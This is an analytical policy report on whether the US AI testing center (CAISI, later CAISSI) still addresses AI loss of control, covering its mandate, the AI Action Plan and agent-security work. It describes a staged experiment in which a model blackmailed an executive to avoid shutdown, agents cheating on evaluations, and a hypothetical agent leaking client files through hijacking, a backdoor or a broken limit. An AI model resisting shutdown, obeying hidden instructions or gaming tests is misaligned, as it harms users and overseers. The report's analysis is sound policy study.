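# Loss of control in the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025

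## What loss of control means and how the US institute changed

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small US government office that tests advanced artificial intelligence models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The office began in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order's definition of "super intelligence", printed in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers what US law already calls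 AI.

The removal of the word "safety" from the institute's name in 2025 raised the question of what else had changed. The center's list of dangers still named some, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks or weapons work. The worry that an AI system might itself escape human control had weaker support, because it concerns events that mostly have not happened yet and because the new administration associated it with the previous one. Determining whether the center still works on this danger requires precise terms, because several different dangers look alike.

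### Loss of control and misalignment

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. The term does not cover an oddly behaving system that its operator can easily stop, or a dangerous system that does exactly what a criminal tells it to do.

Other writers define loss of control differently. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared definitions from research papers, policy documents and bills and found no consensus. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by scientists, reserves the term for systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition, which includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Scholars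 also disagree about how capable the system must be. Some discuss only superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, and they give human extinction as an example. They arrived at these degrees by plotting twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic impact as a stand-in for both. They concede that the boundaries are inexact, and the chart is better read as a way to sort scenarios than as a measurement.

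On that scale, the definition used above starts at the bounded degree. Deviations fall short of it, but they are what a testing office can observe. Evaluators cannot run a trial of a permanent catastrophe, but they can watch for an agent that ignores a limit inside a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or conceals what it did there. Most evidence that a government cares about loss of control will therefore be work on small precursors. There has been no federal test of the strict kind under either president.

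Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can lead to loss of control but is often harmless. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a trivial example in which a model advises someone to walk to the car wash and leave the car at home. It also gives an alarming one from an experiment that the AI company Anthropic deliberately staged. A model at a simulated firm read fictional emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. According to CSIS, such experiments have not shown that any model now in public use has a lasting goal hostile to human control, but the researchers who run them cannot fully explain the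 behavior or reliably prevent it.

Loss of control can also happen without misalignment. Stix and colleagues count "pure malfunctions" as a second trigger. These are faults with no wrong goal behind them that could set a system running in a way that people struggle to stop. They expect such faults to occur occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem completely.

### One leak, four causes

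An agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser, a code environment or email. Suppose a firm gives an agent access to its shared drive and a mail account so that it can compare bids from suppliers. The firm later finds its client files on a server it does not own, and the log shows that the agent opened the folder containing them and sent the contents out.

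Perhaps an employee who was about to join a competitor told the agent to bundle up the client files and mail them to a private address, and the agent complied. That is misuse, which means harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool.

Or perhaps nobody inside the firm did anything wrong. One bid contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading it to forward the client folder. The agent had to read the bid to do its job, and it treated the instruction as though its user had typed it. This is agent hijacking, an attack in which instructions hidden in data that an agent reads make it act against its user.

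A backdoor is harder to find because the behavior may stay dormant for months. In this version, the company that built the model trained it to behave well until a chosen trigger appears, such as the name of a certain defense contractor among the bidders, and then to send out any files it can reach. The order came from that company, long before the firm bought the product, and not from a user or a document.

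In the remaining version nobody wanted the files to leave. The firm asked for the most complete comparison possible and told the agent to keep everything in house. The agent lacked some figures, found an outside analysis service that would supply them in exchange for data, and uploaded the client folder. Its training had rewarded finished work more strongly than respect for limits, so the limit gave way. Here the cause is misalignment. (A backdoor also frustrates what the user intends, so a loose reading of "misalignment" would take it in. The difference that matters is that somebody planted the backdoor, while nobody planted the goal that led the agent to the analysis service.)

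US agencies eventually adopted much the same distinction. In October 2026 the center, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a document that NIST lists as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or the means of human oversight. "Uninstructed" excludes anything that the operator or an adversary directed. The definition therefore excludes the leaks by the disloyal employee and the hijacked agent, and probably the planted backdoor too, if its maker counts as an adversary. Only the upload to the analysis service clearly qualifies.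 A control incident is milder than loss of control in one respect, since it can occur even if the operator stops the agent within a minute.

The cause matters even though the files are gone either way, partly because the remedies differ. Against misuse, a developer can train models to refuse and can watch for suspicious accounts. Against hijacking, it can build agents that treat what they read as information and follow instructions only from their users. A buyer worried about backdoors can inspect the model or choose another supplier. Misalignment calls for better training, for interpretability (research on explaining a model's outputs from its internal workings) and for what researchers call AI control, meaning measures intended to keep an AI system's use safe even if the system is misaligned.

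Some defenses work whatever the cause of a leak. If the agent in the example had never had access to the client folder, none of the four leaks could have happened. A government might therefore lower the risk of loss of control while thinking only about spies and criminals, which makes the center's record harder to interpret. Tests can be told apart by whose intention they simulate. Testers are studying hijacking if they plant an attacker's text, however alarming the agent's behavior looks, and misalignment if the agent breaks a rule without anyone pushing it to.

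### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), defined the most powerful models partly by their dangers. It listed help with weapons and cyberattacks, as well as "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The order also required developers of such models to give the government the results of any tests they had run for self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and spread.

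In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, the United States and the United Kingdom each set up a government body to evaluate advanced models, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The British one is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online wiki and not a strong source, reports that Elizabeth Kelly became the American institute's director in February 2024 and that its initial budget was $10 million. NIST built a consortium around the institute that grew to more than 280 members, including companies, universities and public bodies. The consortium kept "Safety" in its title until May 2026, almost a year longer than the institute did, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

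The institute had no power to compel anyone to submit a model. It gained access through voluntary agreements, the first of them with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These allowed pre-release testing, in which the government evaluates a model, with its developer's consent, before the public can use it. NIST lists a joint test of this kind by the American and British institutes. The voluntary arrangement continued after the change of government, and in May 2026 the center reached similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported in *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026).

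In their 2024 platform, quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation. Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the order's clause on evasion of human control and its requirement to report on self-replication. The institute stayed open but did not take part in the international AI summit in Paris that February, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not AI safety.

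As late as May 29, 2025, the institute's planned new name still included the word "Safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited an early draft of a press release that left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). A week after that, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the center would remain inside NIST.

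Observers immediately disagreed about how much the center had changed. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, wrote that its primary role looked "more or less the same". Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. Both pieces appeared in the first weeks after the announcement, when the renamed center had produced almost no work to assess. Neither an office's job description nor a change to its name is enough to show whether it has dropped a subject.

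The dates below run from Biden's order to November 8, 2026, when ABC News published *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on the state of the center.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs his executive order on AI | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2023 | The US and the UK set up AI safety institutes | Wikipedia |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to testing | EA Crux Project |
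| January 20, 2025 | Trump rescinds Biden's order | Congressional Research Service |
| February 2025 | Paris summit takes place without the institute | Axios |
| June 3, 2025 | Lutnick announces the change to CAISI | Commerce Department |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, with seventeen tasks for the center | NIST |
| May 5, 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to testing | ABC Color |
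| June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary oversight of advanced models | Congressional Research Service |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump orders the term "super intelligence"; leading AI companies sign a separate accord | Compton |
| October 16, 2026 | The center and two security agencies publish practices for control incidents | The Vanguard USA |
| November 8, 2026 | The Associated Press reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research | ABC News |

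### Five tests of survival

The center should be compared with the institute as it was, not with an imagined agency devoted to loss of control. Control was a minor theme even in Biden's order. Developers had to report on tests covering biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication was just one more item on the list. The concern can therefore survive in substance without being a priority, provided the center has done something about it. Five tests can show whether it has.

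One test is whether the center's mandate names loss of control, or at least leaves room for it. The wording alone guarantees little, but the staff of a small office can point to it when asked why they are spending time on a subject. Naming the danger is also not especially hard. Stix and colleagues note that California's lawmakers included loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" in Senate Bill 53 and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes it as a systemic risk. The next section applies this test to the June 2025 statement and the center's later descriptions of its work.

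A government can fund research on a problem that its official statements don't mention. A research task in a plan, however, counts for little until it has people, money or published results. This report therefore covers research separately, in the sections on the AI Action Plan and on what happened to its research commitments.

An evaluation would count as a test of loss of control if a model misbehaved in it without direction from a user, attacker or maker. The sections on the center's evaluations of Chinese models and on its agent-security work apply this standard to the published tests. Those sections have to distinguish the four causes of the leaked files, because an impressive result on hijacking can be mistaken for a result on loss of control.

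Whether any of this can last depends on the center's staff, money and independence. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News on November 8 described an office that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move from the center to the White House. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it prominence and funds. The section on access to American models, staff, money and freedom to publish assesses both views.

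The last test is how the government responds to actual incidents. During 2026 companies reported AI systems that had escaped their makers' control. The president answered with the voluntary accord and, in October, a new body that he described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The section on the government's response covers the center's part in it and whether officials treated the events as failures of control or as ordinary cybersecurity breaches.

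## The June 2025 statement and the center's later descriptions of its work

The center's duties come from a list of six tasks that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025. The list includes neither loss of control nor misalignment, and the word "safety" appears in the Commerce Department's text only in the institute's old name. Whether the list rules out work on loss of control is less clear, because that depends largely on how one interprets the word "demonstrable".

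### The six tasks

Lutnick began by saying that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard Kennedy School a day later, found the language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick did not name the standards he was rejecting. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, according to a NIST presentation (2026), so he may have meant rules on those topics rather than tests for weapons.

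The first task on the list is to work with other parts of NIST on guidelines and practices to "measure and improve the security of AI systems", and to help industry write voluntary standards. The task does not limit security to protection against outsiders, so guidance on uncontrolled agents fits within it. A firm whose agent uploads a client folder without being told to has a security problem in any ordinary sense of the word.

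The next task in the statement is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and private evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations under them of "AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security". In these evaluations the center is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That phrase applies only to this task, not to the guidelines or the work on foreign systems.

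Lutnick also asked the center to compare American systems with those of adversaries, and to track the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had already written to him in late May in support of the institute, according to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. They valued its work on "understanding, predicting, and preparing for" China's progress in AI. This gave the office a purpose that both parties accepted and that was unrelated to loss of control.

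A separate task covers security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. Another is to develop and run evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The renaming changed little in this joint work, because the old institute had already set up TRAINS, a joint taskforce on testing AI for national security. The taskforce has kept expanding under the center, according to a note now on NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

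The last task is to represent the United States abroad, and it may be the only one that could work against concern about loss of control. The early draft that a source described to Axios in May kept international engagement among the institute's duties. In the final text, the center is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to secure American dominance of international standards. The European Union's code of practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk, so an American delegate who follows this instruction closely could argue against a rule on the subject.

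### What "demonstrable" rules out

On a strict reading, a risk is demonstrable only if somebody has already shown it, and loss of control is the main example of a risk that nobody has shown. The risks named alongside the word support this reading, since the worry in biosecurity, chemical weapons and most of cybersecurity is misuse. Lutnick kept the references to weapons and cyberattacks from Biden's 2023 order but left out its clause on evasion of human control, and it is hard to believe that his drafters simply overlooked it. Other writers use "demonstrable" in the same way. In a later article, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, Carvao contrasted "demonstrable AI risks" such as cyberattacks on American infrastructure with "the prevailing existential threats discourse", and called it more pragmatic to focus on the former.

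An open reading rests on "such as", which introduces examples and leaves room for others, and on "demonstrable", which means capable of being shown and sets a lower bar than "demonstrated". Lutnick's own examples meet only the lower bar. Evaluators test a model for biosecurity risk by checking whether it can help with steps that a weapons project would involve, and they treat a good score as evidence of risk without waiting for an attack. If that is enough to make biosecurity risk demonstrable, there is a fair case that a model's deception of its operator in a sandbox is a demonstrable risk too. The same task also refers to capabilities that "may pose" risks, which suggests that the office is not confined to harms that have already happened.

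The omission of evasion also proves less than it seems to. Biden's order named nuclear and radiological weapons as well, and Lutnick's three examples leave those out. Hardly anyone would conclude that the center may not help to test whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon, especially when Lutnick names the Department of Energy as a partner. (Most nuclear testing is classified, which may be why a list about unclassified evaluations passes over it. No such excuse is available for evasion of control.)

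Two parts of the strict reading still hold despite these objections. One concerns the word "capabilities", which refers to what a model can do, whereas misalignment is about what it tends to do. The sentence easily covers tests of whether a model can copy itself to another server or hide its activity from a monitor. It could perhaps also cover tests of whether the model would do so unprompted, but only on a looser reading.

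The other part concerns how much a demonstration proves. For a worrying biology test to lead to a real attack, someone must intend harm, and such people plainly exist. Getting from a model that breaks a rule in a sandbox to a loss of control requires more assumptions: the behavior has to persist outside the test, survive attempts to correct it and reach a scale at which people cannot stop it. A skeptical official can therefore accept that misaligned behavior can be demonstrated but deny that loss of control can.

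Much of this dispute can be avoided when loss of control is also a cybersecurity risk, since cybersecurity is one of Lutnick's own examples. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies' October 2026 practices distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. The two overlap when a rogue agent breaks into somebody else's network. The center can therefore study agents that hack without instructions even under the strict reading of "such as".

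On balance, the statement permits work on misaligned behavior but does not require it. "Focus" indicates priorities, so the strict reading is best understood as a fair guess at what Lutnick wanted done first.

### Covert behavior as something an adversary plants

Lutnick's list mentions hidden bad behavior only in the task on adversaries' AI systems, where the center is to assess "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". "Malicious" implies that somebody means harm, and in this task that would be a foreign developer. An American model could also learn during training to conceal its rule-breaking because concealment earned better scores, without anyone having planted the behavior. No task on the list describes that case.

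The standard of evidence also differs. The center may look into "potential" flaws and the "possibility" of a backdoor in foreign systems, while the task covering testing by agreement with developers uses the word "demonstrable". A suspicion is therefore enough to justify examining a Chinese model. The center's evaluations of Chinese models rest partly on the foreign-systems clause.

However, in the introduction to the list, the department also promised to find "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", which could include a misaligned American model. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the center's December 2025 account of its work, includes research on whether backdoors can be detected at all and doesn't mention where the model comes from. Such research might also help expose concealed behavior that nobody planted, although the page doesn't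 claim this.

By October 2026 the center had a category called "control incident." National Law Review reports that it excludes deliberately backdoored models, so it covers misbehavior that nobody planted, which the June 2025 clause does not.

### Focus areas, web pages and job notices

On March 27, 2026, NIST staff briefed the agency's advisory committee on their AI work, and their presentation listed five focus areas for the center. The table matches these with the tasks from June 2025. The matches are loose because each focus area is a single line on a slide.

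| Task in June 2025 | Closest focus area in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security guidelines and voluntary standards | Support the secure deployment of US AI |
| Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations | None |
| Comparison of US and adversary systems | Track strategic competition between the US and China |
| Foreign backdoors and influence | Protect US AI from adversaries |
| Coordination with other agencies | None |
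| Representation abroad | Shape the international environment to support the adoption of US AI |
| None | Support the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the US economy |

Domestic adoption, which had not been a separate task in June 2025, was now first on the list. None of the five areas mentioned testing models for dangerous capabilities, although later slides describe evaluations in cyber, chemistry and biology and list the members of TRAINS. The presentation does not use the word "demonstrable". It uses "alignment" in headings about NIST's conformity with the Action Plan and in an instruction to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

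The same presentation nevertheless includes research on misalignment. Under the heading of securing agents, NIST told the committee that the center had published "novel research on how AI agents attempt to cheat on standardized evaluations". This cheating is misalignment because nobody instructs the agent to do it and no attacker gains from it. In the terms of the leaked client files, it falls in the same category as the agent that broke a limit to finish its job.

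Job notices from that winter show the same pattern. In NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026), open from February 3 to February 23, the center sought people to study agent hijacking, data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's safeguards) and "specification gaming" (satisfying the letter of an instruction or scoring rule while defeating its purpose). Specification gaming is the only one of the four that needs no attacker or misbehaving user, and it fits the definition of misalignment. NIST asked for experience in building AI software, adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on models) or cybersecurity, but not in alignment.

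NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, last updated on September 30, 2026, gives the Agent Security team nearly the same assignment, with "reward hacking" in place of "specification gaming". Reward hacking is specification gaming in which a model exploits flaws in the signal that trains or scores it. The page describes six teams, two of which, Cyber and Chem/Bio, correspond to Lutnick's examples. None of the six focuses on misalignment or loss of control.

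The plainest official mention of misalignment was in a request for information on agent security that the center opened to the public in early 2026. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST RFI*, a secondary account, the center warned that models can behave harmfully "even without malicious input", through specification gaming or misaligned goals. NIST's summary for the advisory committee omitted that warning but mentioned "unique security threats" and ways to constrain and monitor what agents can access.

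The center's work may not reflect concern about loss of control, since any testing office has to care about cheating that spoils its measurements. Encouraging adoption is another possible motive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, listed "AI Agent Misbehaviors" beside poisoning and hijacking as one of three main challenges to agent security. The institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* complains that federal agencies hold back from using agents because they fear the security risks. Customers who want dependable agents and researchers who fear uncontrollable ones can ask for some of the same tests, and the March 2026 focus areas leave more room for the customers' concerns.

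### Reactions to the renaming

Those who saw continuity were thinking of the center's testing work. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", MacKenzie reported for the group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson pointed to security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and risks from domestic and foreign models but did not mention loss of control, so he could be right about the core mission even if that smaller theme had disappeared. His group also wanted Congress to give the center more resources and authority, which gave it a good reason to welcome the center warmly after it had just escaped closure.

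MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that, according to Lutnick, the rebranding would not abandon safety concerns. His published statement contains no such assurance. The closest passage is the promise about national security standards.

Critics gave more weight to the removal of "safety" from the center's name. In June 2025 Carvao objected that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation, which fairly describes the six tasks. When NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its consortium in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as a continuation of the same trend. The consortium's six new task groups covered subjects such as evaluation, documentation, and chemical and biological security, but none was devoted to control. FedScoop also pointed out that the old consortium had published no record of its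 meetings or accomplishments, so it is hard to tell what was lost when the name changed.

Before the announcement, Axios had suggested a better indicator than the name, namely the resources the administration would put into NIST.

### Wording against practice

The official wording has affected the center's terms with the companies it tests. When the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

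The center's later work did not follow the statement exactly. Lutnick had spoken of "unclassified evaluations", but the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* support testing in classified environments. The consortium also changed. By October 2026 it had a Task Group 8 on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, whose members commented on the AI incident response practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

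The center's list of tasks barely changed over this period. Its main page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the six tasks of June 2025, replacing "AI" with "SI" and keeping the phrase "demonstrable risks". Directly beneath them, NIST features the center's research on agents that cheat in evaluations. The tasks give no indication of this research, and a reader who saw only the research might think the center has a mandate it does not have.

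Readers also cannot tell from a web page how much work lies behind a phrase. "Reward hacking" on a team's list could refer to a year of experiments or one blog post. If an office's instructions permit work on a subject but don't require it, the office can drop the subject without violating them, and outsiders may not notice for months. When NIST had to say which instruction the incident practices carried out, it cited a recommendation in the AI Action Plan.

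## What the AI Action Plan asked for on interpretability, control and robustness

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, seven weeks after the center got its new name, and NIST cited the plan when it published the incident practices. *Winning the Race* (2025), as the plan is titled, sets out policies under thirty headings, from data centers and export controls to job training. One heading calls for "breakthroughs" in interpretability, control and robustness, on the grounds that the armed forces cannot easily use systems whose behavior nobody can predict. Several analysts took the heading as a sign that the government feared losing control of AI, which would also be a reason to fund this research.

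### A plan with no "shalls"

President Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, and gave his staff 180 days to write it, according to CSET. Three senior officials signed it, including his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, but most of the drafting fell to Dean Ball, who then worked in Kratsios's office. Ball described the result as a "should" document without any "shalls" in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave shortly after leaving government. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* drew the same distinction on the day of publication: an executive order directs agencies, while the plan only recommends. (In an online archive of AI policy, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) carries the label "enacted", but Congress passed nothing. The White House simply issued the document.)

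Ball limited the plan's more than 90 recommendations to things agencies could do under existing law and with existing budgets. Agencies could therefore start at once, but any new research program would have to compete for money with work they were already funding. He also remarked that the provisions of executive orders that agencies carry out are the ones with deadlines. None of the three recommendations on interpretability, control and robustness has a deadline or a budget.

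Trump signed three executive orders that day to carry out parts of the plan. They covered permits for data centers, exports of American AI and ideological bias in the models that the government buys. Jenny Marron of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, pointed out that all three dealt with the parts of the plan that speed up American AI, and she asked whether the security parts would get orders too. She feared that agencies with shrinking budgets and staff would have to make trade-offs.

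### Unpredictable systems and the armed forces

The White House's AI Action Plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers know in general how large language models work, the plan says, but often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. This makes it hard for them to predict what a given system will do, and hard for military and intelligence officers to use it where lives are at stake. The plan concludes that the United States could get more out of AI in national security if researchers solved these problems.

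The same concession could also support a concern about misalignment, because if nobody can explain a model's outputs, nobody can rule out that it is misaligned, even when it performs well. The officials considered only the difficulty of using an AI system that a commander cannot trust, and did not raise the possibility of one that people cannot stop. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), kept to the same concern and called unpredictability "unacceptable" in defense and intelligence work.

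To get the breakthroughs, the White House recommended a technology program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with the center and the National Science Foundation as partners. The program would advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Adversarial robustness is narrower than the robustness in the heading because it concerns only hostile inputs. For example, an adversarially robust agent might resist hidden instructions but still fail when a sensor gets dusty.

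The White House also wanted the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal spending on AI research, to prioritize interpretability, control and robustness. Under the preceding heading of the Action Plan, it had asked for the same priority for research into new kinds of AI with greater capabilities.

The last recommendation was a hackathon at which invited American academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation, the center and academic partners were to coordinate it, with no designated lead.

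Two of the center's seventeen tasks in the plan concern this research, and the center leads neither effort. DARPA would decide what the program studied, so its understanding of "control" would matter more than the center's.

### Three meanings of "control"

The AI Action Plan uses "control" in the heading and in the recommendation on the strategic plan, "AI control systems" in the one on DARPA, and "use control" in the one on the hackathon. It does not define any of these phrases. Elsewhere in the Action Plan, "control" mostly refers to exports and access to data, so those passages don't clarify what it means here.

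Suppose a military depot uses an agent to predict which spare parts it will need and order them. AI safety researchers who work on control would assume that the agent might be working against the depot and ask what would limit the damage. They might have a simpler, more trusted model check each order, store the activity log where the agent cannot edit it, and require a person to approve anything unusual. To test these safeguards, they would tell a copy of the agent to sabotage the depot without getting caught, and count how often it succeeded. If an agency understood "control" this way, it would fund monitors, permission schemes and exercises of that kind, and nothing else in the plan would bear so directly on loss of control.

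To an engineer, however, a control system is a mechanism that measures what a machine is doing and corrects it, like a thermostat or an autopilot. The phrase "AI control systems" fits that usage at least as well, especially in a recommendation addressed to DARPA, which develops aircraft and robots. On this reading, DARPA would pay for mathematical limits on how far a neural network can push a machine, or for a conventional autopilot that takes over when an AI-flown drone leaves its safe range of speed and height. The depot's version might be a rule that caps how fast stock can rise or fall. Such work guards against malfunction, which can also cause loss of control. It does less about misalignment, because the engineer is preparing for gusts of wind and faulty sensors rather than for a system that misreports its own readings to get around a limit.

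In nuclear weapons work, "use control" means the measures that stop anyone from setting off a weapon without authorization. The Department of Energy, which maintains the weapons, is one of the hackathon's proposed hosts. If the phrase came from there, the testers would check whether strangers can give the depot's agent orders, or whether a thief can run a stolen copy of it. The research to fund would be identity checks, locks on model files and ways to make a model refuse unauthorized requests, all defenses against misuse. Breaking Defense compared the hackathon to "Hack the Pentagon", a competition in which outsiders attack the Defense Department's systems harmlessly and report what they find, which fits the nuclear meaning well. The phrase could also refer to an operator's control over a system in use, in which case a tester might check whether the depot's stop command works.

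The analysts who welcomed the passage did not clarify what it meant by "control." The law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* (2025), listed "AI control" among the ideas that AI safety experts would recognize, but did not ask whether the officials meant the same thing by it. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised the discussion of "interpretability and control" but described all three recommendations as ways to advance interpretability. CSET described the hackathon only as crowdsourced testing for vulnerabilities, omitting "use control." Their praise for research on control is therefore little guide to what DARPA would study.

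Ball said he sent each heading's recommendations to the agencies with a stake in them and negotiated the text with them, so the three phrases may have come from different offices, which could explain the loose wording. He also told Statecraft that some items in the plan were vague because he had not had time to settle them, though he did not name this one.

"Control" is most likely to have the safety researchers' meaning where it appears by itself between interpretability and robustness, since people in that field often group the three. In the DARPA recommendation, the phrase could have either meaning. In the hackathon recommendation, it probably concerns authorization, which has little to do with loss of control.

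### The passage on frontier models

A separate section near the end of the plan covers the testing of frontier models, the most capable ones. The White House warned there that these models "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Its examples were cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, along with "novel security vulnerabilities". It did not repeat Lutnick's word "demonstrable" in this section, and it restored the radiological and nuclear weapons that his list had omitted.

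The center has a much larger role in this work than in the DARPA program. The White House asked it to lead evaluations of frontier systems in partnership with their developers, and the study of adversaries' systems, including possible backdoors. Agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers and keep a set of national-security tests up to date.

The officials justified testing American models on the grounds that America is ahead, so the risks in its models are probably the ones adversaries' models will soon pose. On this view, American models are worrying mainly as a sign of what foreign models will be like. The same reasoning could apply to misalignment, since a tendency to deceive found in an American model might later appear in a Chinese one, but cyberattacks and weapons are cases of misuse rather than misalignment.

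The passage does not mention misalignment or loss of control. The closest phrase is "novel security vulnerabilities", since an agent that breaks out of its limits weakens the security of the network where it runs, but "vulnerability" usually means a weakness that an attacker exploits, and the plan's cybersecurity passages describe attackers who corrupt training data or feed a model deceptive inputs. The recommendation on foreign systems repeats Lutnick's clause on backdoors and malicious behavior almost word for word. The plan, like NIST's later presentation, uses "alignment" only in unrelated senses, such as the alignment of allies' export policies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, also looked for loss of control, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) and superintelligence, and found none of them under any name.

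Other parts of the plan account for problems that no attacker causes. In the introduction, the officials promised to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". They wanted AI in safety-critical uses to have instruments that detect shifts in performance, and they asked NIST and the center to help industry prepare teams that respond when AI systems fail. An agent that exceeds its instructions could count as a failed system. These passages offer little basis for work on loss of control, but they are broader than the examples in the frontier passage.

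Mowshowitz thought those examples left out the most important concerns, but he minded little because he thought actions matter more than stated motives. The text partly supports him, since the center is to test for "national security risks" and the text does not limit these to cyberattacks and weapons. But the officials also told the center to work with agencies that have expertise in those two areas. The center could add a test for misalignment, though those agencies would be unlikely to suggest one.

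### Safety under another name, or reliability for users

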